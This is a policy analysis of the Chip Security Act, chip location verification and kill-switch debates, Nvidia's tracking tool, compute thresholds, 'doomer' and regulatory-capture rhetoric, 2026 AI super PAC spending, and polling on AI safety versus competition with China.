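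A smuggler can delay a chip's answer but can't speed it up. A fast answer therefore shows that the chip is near, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy or the cable takes an indirect route. If a landmark in Singapore receives an answer after 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km, including in Singapore or in Guangzhou in southern China. The method also works poorly near borders. Distinguishing a local chip from one in China using a landmark in northern Vietnam would require answers within a millisecond or two, and real networks are rarely that quick.

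A smuggler could also copy the chip's key and have another machine near the landmark respond in its place, so the check is only as reliable as the key's protection. If the owner removes the software, the chip stops responding, which gives officials a reason to visit the buyer but doesn't reveal where the chip went.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

The sponsors of the Chip Security Act describe it as a law against smuggling. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Brian Mast said that exporters need confidence that chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military". The committee approved the bill 42–0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Senator Warren, who also supports the bill, said in December that "any chip that leaves the United States should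 be tagged", Eastland reports.

The bill has changed considerably since Senator Tom Cotton introduced it. The table compares the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a July redraft in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version Representative Bill Huizenga offered as an amendment to the defence bill.

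| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 redraft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement for exported chips | Location verification | Location verification | A way to verify whether chips have gone illegally to countries of concern |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Names on-site audits and written certification as acceptable methods | No | Yes | Yes |
| Orders a study of ways to check what chips are computing and to alter smuggled ones | Yes | No | No |
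| Clause on kill switches | None | The act doesn't direct officials to require them | The same |

All three texts deal mainly with location, and none requires developers to report training runs or cloud providers to check their customers, so "anti-smuggling" is a fair description of their purpose. Mast's committee says the bill will "prevent" smuggling, but a location check can only detect it, and a smuggled chip still works in China. A check may deter resellers who fear losing their supply, but making a smuggled chip useless requires remote disabling.

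Warren's word "tagged" suggests more than the 2026 amendment requires. A company could comply through regular inspections or inventories, or an American cloud company could certify that it still controls all its chips. Delay checks are a third option. Inspections depend on the customer letting the inspectors in. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for smuggling, after some of its inspections were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

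According to the 2025 versions of the bill, tracking might also let the United States ship more chips to more partners under looser rules, because officials could trust that the chips would stay there. The bill's sponsors rarely stress this argument, but people who want American technology to spread could support the bill because of it.

### The "kill switch" dispute

A back door is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal protections, and a kill switch lets someone turn a device off remotely. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, the weaker chip designed for China. According to a news story reposted by aggregoctt, the regulator claimed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology".

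Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* said that the company's chips had none of these features and shouldn't have them, so the statement both answered Beijing and lobbied Washington. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) notes that the statement's author, Nvidia's security chief David Reber, had been a US government cybersecurity official.

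The regulator offered no public test results in the quoted claim, and Beijing had another reason to discourage purchases because it wanted developers to use Chinese chips. But the regulator's suspicion about American intentions had some basis. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* reports that a US lawmaker had proposed combining location verification with "boot restrictions", which can stop a chip from starting up. Cotton's bill ordered a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of smuggled chips. It would have made the commerce secretary require any such method the secretary judged appropriate, without another vote in Congress.

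House drafters removed that study in July 2025, the month before Nvidia's statement. They added a clause saying that nothing in the act directs the commerce secretary to require kill switches, which leaves open whether the secretary could choose to require them. The 2026 amendment lets the secretary impose "enhanced" mechanisms later, after studying any method that seems suitable for preventing unauthorised use. But a court might well read the kill-switch clause as a sign that Congress didn't want such switches. Legislators could remove the doubt by writing that nothing in the act *allows* the secretary to require them.

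Nvidia's best argument is that any system that can remotely disable thousands of chips is a single point of failure, because a hacker who gets control of it can disable them too. The company compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws.

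These comparisons don't work as well against location checks. The Clipper Chip let officials read private messages, whereas a delay check shows only that a chip is within some distance of a server. Nvidia says in its statement that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", and gives phone-finding services as an example. It doesn't argue against location checks. Using the statement to oppose every form of chip tracking therefore goes beyond what Nvidia wrote, although the words "No Spyware" in the title make that reading more likely.

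### Security, privacy and cost

Location checks carry some security risk. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that building them into chips could compromise the systems that use those chips. Any extra software gives attackers something else to exploit, especially if it runs on every advanced chip abroad. Regular inspections avoid this problem, and the 2026 amendment tells officials to prioritize reducing cybersecurity risks when designing later requirements. But the drafters also weakened one safeguard. The 2025 redraft disclaimed any mechanism that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, while the 2026 text disclaims only those that would "meaningfully undermine" it.

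Either side could cite a case from October 2026. The Vanguard USA reports that someone used a monitoring tool that had been left exposed to link 32 restricted Nvidia chips to the state-owned company China Telecom. The monitoring data revealed a probable breach of export controls, but only because outsiders could see data that should have been private.

The privacy objection applies more to records than to delay checks. A large data centre doesn't move, and its location is often public. But the amendment would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current end user of every covered chip abroad, and it doesn't define "end user". If the term means the data centre's operator, the record would be a list of buildings and their operators. If it includes the companies that rent the chips, American officials would have a list of who does AI work around the world, which a foreign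 government could reasonably call surveillance. The amendment excludes chips inside the United States and those not meant for data centres, so it wouldn't cover most of the devices that Nvidia's statement mentions, such as medical scanners and game consoles.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need only ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. The estimate excludes what chipmakers would spend to meet new licence conditions, because companies have no right to an export licence. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that mandatory tracking would discourage exports and help Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. That could happen if foreign buyers distrust the checks, but the amendment lets the secretary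 waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness.

### Nvidia's tracking requirement

Nvidia had meanwhile built its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a program on their servers that reads data about their chips and sends it to an Nvidia service, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains. The program, whose code is public, can read data but not change anything. It can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, but not on the previous generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Nvidia's location software estimates which country a chip is in from communication delays, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026).

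The tool was voluntary at first. In early November 2026, Nvidia required it for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferential access to chips. On 30 November, days before Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia extended the requirement to all companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing power, known as "neoclouds". They must use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*.

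Nvidia can still object to remote disabling, since the tool doesn't turn anything off, and it can still say that its chips contain no spyware, because the program runs on the customer's server. But it can no longer easily argue that location checks are impractical or inherently unsafe. The tool also weakens the principle of user control. A neocloud knows about the software and agrees to it, but if it refuses, it may lose access to the chips its business depends on.

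The requirement is also in tension with Huang's testimony. He told senators that the smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer" and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, The Korea Times reports. That is a good explanation of why sales records fail, but a delay check tests the chip directly and doesn't depend on those records.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act can argue that a law is still necessary. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has announced no penalties for customers who fail to comply. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, but TecnoAndroid points out that this number doesn't show how well the tool works against smuggling. A rule for cloud companies may also miss smugglers who pose as other kinds of buyer. Nvidia can drop its requirement at any time, and the requirement doesn't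 bind competitors such as AMD. Opponents of the bill can answer that a company can fix a faulty tool faster than Congress can amend a law.

### Compute thresholds and "regulating math"

Rules that make developers report large training runs need to define "large". President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and California's SB 53 uses the same number. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk".

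An Nvidia H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 10,000 of them would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Supporters of compute thresholds therefore say that the thresholds spare small developers, who could never afford such a run. A developer can also work out before training starts whether the rule will apply, which it couldn't do if the rule depended on the finished model's capabilities.

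Opponents call compute oversight "regulating math". Training a model does consist of arithmetic, and the threshold does count arithmetic operations. But all software runs on arithmetic, and bank fraud is still illegal when someone uses software to commit it. A reporting rule also doesn't forbid any calculation. A stronger objection is that arithmetic is harmless in itself, so counting it is a poor way to find dangerous models. Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047.

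### The "LLM Mirage"

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, develop this complaint into a general criticism of American policy. LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They argue as follows:

1. Officials wanted to stop people from using AI as a weapon, for instance to design pathogens or attack computer networks.
2. They never defined "weaponization" precisely, and intentions and uses are hard to measure.
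3. Computing power is easy to measure, and research had shown that models improve predictably as developers use more of it.
4. Officials therefore used computing power to indicate danger, and over time limiting it became the goal.

Gupta and Reddie say the rules therefore miss dangerous systems. The Ukrainian military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest LLMs, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Someone in China created a set of images for training a small model to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Neither system would come near a threshold of 10²⁶.

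The other consequence is political. When the Trump administration withdrew the AI diffusion rule, it cited burdens on industry and relations with other countries but did not discuss which weapons the rule might have prevented. Gupta and Reddie think a clear definition of the harm would have forced officials to address that question. They may be too hopeful, because an administration that wants to sell chips can also change the definition.

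Gupta and Reddie's examples are strong evidence against the idea that a model's computing power measures its danger, but weaker evidence against reporting thresholds. Biden's order justified those thresholds by the risk that very capable general models would help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A rule meant to find such models doesn't fail because it doesn't cover software for aiming drones. Gupta and Reddie also discuss limits on training and limits on chips together, although a reporting threshold can be useful even if export controls on chips are not.

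They don't dismiss computing power, but they want independent evaluators to test continually what AI systems can do, and officials to adjust the thresholds to match the results. They acknowledge that developers could tailor their models to the tests and that testing might favour those with privileged access to it. The "regulating math" camp would notice another drawback, which is that anyone wishing to release or export "advanced capabilities" would have to show that these don't materially increase risk, however little computing power was involved. This rule would cover a small, dangerous model that a threshold misses, but it could also require a start-up to prove the safety of a model that a threshold of 10²⁶ would have exempted.

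## Arguments about the speaker: "doomers", regulatory capture and profit

Many replies in the AI debate criticize the speaker rather than the proposal. Nvidia has blamed a chip rule on "doomer science fiction", David Sacks has accused Anthropic of frightening people to hurt its competitors, and Nvidia's critics say it puts profit before country. Any of these charges could be true even if the accused is right about chips or audits.

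### When a motive is evidence

A speaker's motive matters when listeners can't check a claim themselves. In 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of chip diversion. Most people couldn't verify this, and he had a commercial reason to say it, so they had grounds for caution even before he conceded that some chips had reached China.

A speaker's motive matters much less when anyone can check the reasons given. Huang also argues that Nvidia's sales to China take business from Huawei. Whether they do depends mainly on how many chips Chinese factories can make, regardless of who makes the argument.

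Both cases can be tested by asking whether the claim would be just as convincing from someone else, such as a retired engineer who owns no technology shares. If it would, attacking the original speaker's motive adds nothing. If the claim would lose support because it rested on what the original speaker privately knew or promised, their motive is relevant.

Even then, a selfish motive doesn't make a claim false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that chip tracking is expensive. A chipmaker would call it expensive 95% of the time if it were, and 90% of the time if it weren't, so the chipmaker's complaint should raise the listener's estimate only to about 51%. A senator who supports tracking would call it expensive 30% of the time if it were, and 5% if it weren't, so hearing this from the senator instead should raise the estimate to about 86%. The chipmaker's complaint is very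 weak evidence that tracking is expensive, but it would be a mistake to treat it as proof that tracking is cheap.

The hardest cases are those where the interested party also knows the most. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they don't understand AI turn for help to dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. Legislators would stay ignorant without the companies' advice, but that advice may mislead them. An outside audit is useful because legislators can rely on the auditor's findings instead of the company's word.

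### "Doomer", from AI catastrophe to chip sales

By 2008, people in online forums about dwindling oil supplies were using the word "doomer" for those who expected society to collapse. In the AI disputes of 2023, it meant someone who feared that advanced AI might destroy humanity. According to Dazed, the opposing camp called themselves accelerationists and wanted to develop powerful AI as fast as possible. Some people accepted the doomer label. Emmett Shear, who later ran OpenAI for a few days, did so in August 2023, but said he was an accelerationist about practically everything except human-level AI.

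People use "doomer" for at least three beliefs: that an AI catastrophe is likely enough to justify precautions, that it is probable, and that it is certain. Hardly anyone in the policy debate holds the third belief, and someone who did would have little reason to lobby for a chip bill. Critics can apply the word to someone who holds the first belief and let listeners assume the third. *Some reasons to not say "Doomer"* objects that the word makes an identity out of a conclusion that a person could revise given new evidence.

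Critics disagree about what "doomers" have done wrong. Salon (2024) accused them of doing more than the accelerationists to speed up the race to AGI. Nvidia made nearly the opposite complaint in 2025.

In September 2025 the Senate was considering the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones. The New York Times (2025) reported on 9 September that Nvidia was calling the Republican proposal left-wing paranoia from AI "doomers", according to TipRanks' summary, *Nvidia increases attacks on lawmakers pushing AI restrictions, NYT says*.

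Nvidia said that President Biden's AI diffusion rule was "based on doomer science fiction" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much*). In another statement, it called the GAIN AI Act "just another variation" of that rule, though it allowed that the bill might have good intentions (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says 'We never deprive American customers'*, 2025). Readers who saw both statements could conclude that the bill came from "doomers" too.

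The law firm Akin Gump reports in *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* that Sacks, then the White House AI czar, was urging Senate Republicans to drop the bill that month. He used a similar idea in October when he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering".

"Doomers" was a poor description of most of the bill's supporters, because it implied that they feared an imaginary danger and wanted less AI. They were trying to send more chips to companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which people who wanted AI development to stop would be unlikely to do. Senator Jim Banks, the sponsor, wanted Americans to get the chips first. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement published by Gizmodo that every advanced chip sold abroad was one that the United States couldn't use to "accelerate American R&D". Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill because they hoped to secure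 their own supply, according to CCE Online News.

Other supporters of chip controls also gave reasons unrelated to human extinction. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, began his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026) by calling the moment a "historic opportunity". He defended export controls as a way to preserve America's advantages over China.

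The "doomer" label fits part of the coalition behind chip controls. Anthropic supports the controls and warns of catastrophe, and some of Biden's officials supported them because they feared what China might do if it reached AGI first. But even a "doomer" can be right that chips are scarce. Whether a sale to China leaves an American buyer without a chip depends on supply, whatever the speaker believes about extinction.

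Huang has also questioned his critics' motives. On the podcast No Priors, he said that the intentions of those who promote the "doomers' narrative" are not in society's best interests, according to Zuhair in *NVIDIA CEO Says You Shouldn't Talk Bad About AI*. He called the label "China hawk" a "badge of shame". The Vandenberg Coalition, a foreign policy group, replied that it wore the label with pride. David Sacks, Huang's most useful ally in the White House, also says he considers himself a China hawk in Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025).

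### What regulatory capture means

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that established firms may welcome strict regulation because requirements such as licences keep newcomers out. In 2006, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó defined capture much more broadly, as the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any form, which would include nearly all successful lobbying.

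Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define regulatory capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. A company that lobbies out of self-interest for a law that serves the public interest therefore doesn't meet the definition. The definition also covers companies that lobby for weak rules or none, which most people who complain about capture in AI overlook.

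To prove regulatory capture, an accuser has to show that the policy is bad as well as expose a motive, and whether the policy is bad is usually what the two sides were already arguing about. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, the answers included 14 different goals. Someone who cares most about innovation and someone who cares most about preventing harm could therefore disagree about whether the same law was capture.

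The study rests on 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities and civil society. Most of them feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said AI companies had yet to make a commercial success of their products, so they had little to protect. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, so that reason no longer applies. The other said talk of regulatory barriers made no sense when training a model could cost a billion dollars. This argument still holds, because a company that can pay for such a model can also pay an auditor.

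The interviewees thought industry influenced policy mainly through agenda-setting, which came up in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy, which came up in 13. The interviewer may have influenced these counts by showing people a list of possible methods before asking which ones mattered. The researchers also contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, which may have made worries about weak rules more common. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

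Wei and colleagues add that some companies' accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests. That is also an argument about motive, so the same test applies to it. For example, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the risk of capture as one argument against a central AI regulator, and says that capture can happen without corruption. That argument is about how agencies tend to behave, so its merits would be the same if a large AI company made it.

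### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

On 14 October 2025, Sacks replied on X to a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

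The second claim is hard to believe. State legislators introduced more than 1,100 AI bills that year, which is a lot to attribute mainly to one company. Clark's essay also does little to support the first claim, since a person can sincerely fear something and still work for a company that benefits when others fear it too.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive published a fuller reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Much of it was also about the speaker. He mentioned a $200 million defence contract, Anthropic's public praise for Trump's AI Action Plan and its hiring of both Republicans and Democrats. These facts may have reassured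 the White House, but they don't show whether Anthropic's policies hurt start-ups.

His other points were more relevant. He said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption for smaller companies in California's SB 53. He also said that start-ups were among its most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense. That last argument is incomplete because some start-ups train competing models, and a company trying to capture regulation would want to hurt only those start-ups.

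The dispute resumed in August 2026. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said Amodei had reportedly predicted that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Baker didn't name his sources. Anthropic called the claim "complete and utter nonsense", Kahn reports.

Sacks repeated the capture charge. Amodei answered that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Sacks then warned that a regulatory agency would become a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, and that companies would have to wait for their models to be approved. This was a better argument, because an agency that had to approve every model could cause delays whatever Amodei's motives were. But it doesn't apply to SB 53, which doesn't require approval.

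Kahn compares AI companies with restaurants. Big chains can probably comply with food safety rules more easily, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the rules make its diners better off. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, though opening a restaurant costs far less than training an advanced AI model.

### What capture would predict

The charge that Anthropic wants to shut out competitors leads to predictions about the laws it supports.

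| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| It favours rules that weigh most on small firms | SB 53 puts most of its duties on companies with revenue above $500 million |
| It seeks exemptions for established firms | SB 53 has no such exemption and applies to Anthropic |
| It prefers the more demanding bill | It was lukewarm about SB 1047 and fully supported the weaker SB 53 |
| It supports duties that it already meets | The major developers already published safety plans |
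| Other large developers join it | OpenAI's president helped fund a campaign against strict rules |

Only the fourth prediction clearly came true. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law so that competitors have to meet the same standard. That could be part of Anthropic's reasoning, but under SB 53 those competitors would be other large developers, not the start-ups that Sacks said he was defending.

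The third prediction needs care, because Anthropic would also have had to obey SB 1047 and may simply have disliked the cost. According to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Amodei said the bill's precise tests could have become outdated. He also said he didn't want to "stifle competition or even just be accused" of it. So Anthropic may have wanted the exemption for small firms partly for appearances, but the exemption protects those firms whatever the motive.

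Sacks's argument is stronger when applied to open models. Anthropic keeps its models' weights private, so it could gain from rules that make the most powerful open models riskier to publish, as SB 1047 would have. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models and deal with their particular risks. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to examine such rules closely, but it doesn't show that they are unjustified.

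Critics could also point to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the expert group whose recommendations helped shape SB 53. Anthropic has since announced that he will join the company as its chief global affairs officer. Wei and colleagues list moves between public roles and industry among the channels of influence. But Cuéllar was one of three leaders, anyone can read the group's reasoning, and his new job doesn't change the case for SB 53.

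### "Profit before country"

Critics make a similar charge against Nvidia for opposing chip export controls. *Big Tech CEOs should leave policy to the politicians*, a column in the conservative outlet The Blaze, says there is an "irreconcilable tension" between the national interest and Huang's duty to shareholders. The column responds to Huang's warning that America would lose the AI race if it stopped Nvidia from selling more advanced chips to China.

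Huang's commercial interest is a good reason to check his figures, such as his claim about Huawei's "millions" of chips. But the case for selling chips to China doesn't depend on Huang, since the academics of the Internet Governance Project, who don't sell chips, also oppose the controls. The weaknesses in that case would remain even if Nvidia made no profit from the sales. The Blaze makes a better argument when it says, as Chhabra does, that Beijing acquires foreign technology in order to replace it, because readers can check that claim.

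Another version of the charge is that the industry worries about China only when doing so serves its interests. BusinessWorld's *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House* (2025) notes that Sacks cited Chinese competition as a reason to override state AI laws, while the industry successfully lobbied against making Nvidia serve American customers first. Such inconsistency can suggest that the stated reason isn't the real one. But Sacks thinks America wins the race when the world uses its technology, and on that view selling chips abroad and overriding state laws both help.

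Supporters of chip controls have interests too. Microsoft and Amazon wanted the chips, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back. Amodei says that Anthropic gave up significant revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control, and giving up revenue is better evidence of sincerity than a public statement. But the refusal also benefits Anthropic, because it makes it harder for Chinese competitors to train their models on Claude's answers.

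Politicians sometimes answer the charge by vouching for the company. When a reporter asked the Republican senator Mike Rounds whether Nvidia's goals fully matched national security, he said that its executives "understand that they're an American company" and recognise the importance of export controls (Fortune, 2025). Even if he is right about the executives, a particular sale could still be dangerous.

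### The campaigns of 2026

Both sides in the dispute over AI regulation spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections through super PACs, political committees that are allowed to spend unlimited sums but not to coordinate with candidates. The figures for the two main networks come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
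|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41 | 10 |

Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher success rate, 85% against 59%, doesn't show that its message was more popular. NDTV Profit adds that two of the group's races were still undecided.

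Voters would have had some trouble judging the messages by their source. Leading the Future works through a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission, neither of which has "AI" in its name. It also has a non-profit arm that can pay for "issue ads" without naming its donors, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The same article says that the side calling for tougher rules has its own transparency problem. *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that half of the $80 million Public First Action raised came from Anthropic.

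The networks described their advertising strategy more openly than their arguments to voters. Leading the Future told Fox News, in *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026), that it would use television, streaming, mail and text messages to ensure its candidates were "defined early". It concentrated on primaries, where it thought money did more to make candidates known and influence their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. An advertisement can make a candidate known without mentioning AI. Spending totals don't distinguish advertisements that mentioned AI from those that didn't, so they can't be used to tell whether voters were responding to an argument about AI policy.

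The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on advanced AI, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores still lost, but his defeat helped his side by mobilising AI safety advocates. Many of OpenAI's employees objected to Brockman's donations, and he withdrew a planned gift of $25 million.

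Both networks spent much less after the primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited by HR NEWS. In November, Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, to the House.

Leading the Future's biggest loss was in South Carolina, where the Republican senator Darline Graham received 46.5% of the vote, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Estimates of what Leading the Future and a closely linked committee spent on her race range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. Carson, who co-founded Public First, called the elections "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) also describes a national climate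 that was very unfavorable to Republicans, and several Republicans whom Public First supported lost too, so Graham might have lost regardless of her or her backers' views on AI.

The money did not reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida. He then backed state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed.

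## Whether framing changes public opinion

To measure whether framing changes people's opinions on AI policy, researchers have to divide people at random and give each group a different description of the same proposal. Most polls can't measure this because pollsters usually give everyone the same wording. Election results can't either, because campaigns differ in their candidates, money and timing as well as their messages.

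### Polls and experiments

Suppose one pollster describes an audit rule as consumer protection and finds 64% support, while another describes it as red tape and finds 52%. The wording may explain the 12-point gap, but there may be other reasons for it. Perhaps one pollster surveyed registered voters in April and the other surveyed all adults in June, or one of them had just asked about job losses.

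An experimenter can rule out these explanations by recruiting 1,000 people at once and tossing a coin to decide which description each person reads. The two groups will then be alike on average in age, party and everything else. If each has 500 people, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is

1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 500 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 500) ≈ 0.061

or about six percentage points. A gap of 12 points would therefore be good evidence of a framing effect, but a gap of four could easily be chance.

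Surveying the same people before and after they hear an argument is a weaker method. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of this kind at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People chose to attend the talk, and some may have guessed which answers the organisers hoped for afterwards, so a change in their answers can't be credited to the arguments alone.

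### Three polls on safety and leading China

Recent polls seem to conflict on whether Americans put safety or the race with China first. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concludes that the public appears to want the country to make winning the race "a top national priority". Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports for the polling firm Change Research that voters put safety first. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found more lukewarm support for American leadership.

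| Poll | Sample | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2,000 Americans, spring 2025 | Rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10 | 72% gave at least 6; 37% gave 10 |
| Change Research | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Choose between stricter rules and protecting the US lead over China | A majority chose stricter rules |
| Pew | 3,488 adults, June 2026 | Say how important it is that the US leads in developing AI | 43% extremely or very; 34% somewhat; 22% not too or not at all |

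The RAND and Pew results are closer than their headline figures of 72% and 43%. RAND's figure includes everyone who chose a number above the midpoint, while Pew's leaves out people who said "somewhat". Including them would raise Pew's figure to 77%. The gap between the headline figures therefore doesn't show that enthusiasm for the race fell in a year.

Neither result shows that leading in AI is a top priority for the public, because neither pollster asked people what they would give up for it. Someone who rates AI leadership nine out of ten might still rate safety higher.

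Change Research did ask about a trade-off, but its result should also be read with caution. Swartz doesn't say how large the majority was, and 51% would mean much less than 70%. He describes the downside as "potentially" ceding the lead, which a voter could take to mean a small risk or a near certainty. The trade-off also exists only if strict rules make it harder to keep the lead, which many supporters of safety rules deny.

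The argument that strict AI rules would make America lose its lead over China assumes that America is ahead. Pew found that only 12% of Americans think the United States is ahead in AI development, while 36% think China is, 18% think they are level and 33% aren't sure. A voter who believes China is already ahead may think strict rules would do little harm, or may think they are too risky.

### Why both majorities can be real

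If 100 voters rated the importance of two goals from 0 to 10 and then had to choose between them, the ratings would measure how much they value each goal, and the forced choice would measure which one they value more.

| Voters | Leading China | Safety | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 9 | Safety |
| 32 | 9 | 6 | Leading China |
| 28 | 4 | 7 | Safety |

Here 72% of voters rate leading China at least six out of ten, and 68% choose safety. The 40 voters in the top row did both, and their two answers are consistent.

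In a March 2025 Change Research survey of 2,299 voters, most wanted to keep America's lead in AI and slow China's AI development. Most also preferred stricter rules at home, even if these made American companies less competitive. Opponents of regulation can accurately quote the first result and supporters the second, but someone who hears only one will misjudge what voters want.

### Polls by groups with a position

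Groups that want particular policies ran or paid for several of the other polls. That is a good reason to read the questions, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, commissioned a poll on AI and copyright. In *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, Jones (2026) reports that the poll found more support for guardrails and copyright protection than for the view that America must lead China in technology. Many of the coalition's members fear that AI will take their work, so it had an interest in that result. The comparison is also loose, because "guardrails" could mean anything from a warning label to a licence, and few people object to the word.

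For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between policies, and mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative. The institute paired most options with the strongest objection to them, which is a fairer test than praising a policy and then asking about it. It also tried several questions in more than one wording and reports that support for oversight persisted. This is good evidence that support doesn't depend on the wording if each person was randomly assigned one version. If the same people saw every version, some may have stuck to their earlier answers to be consistent.

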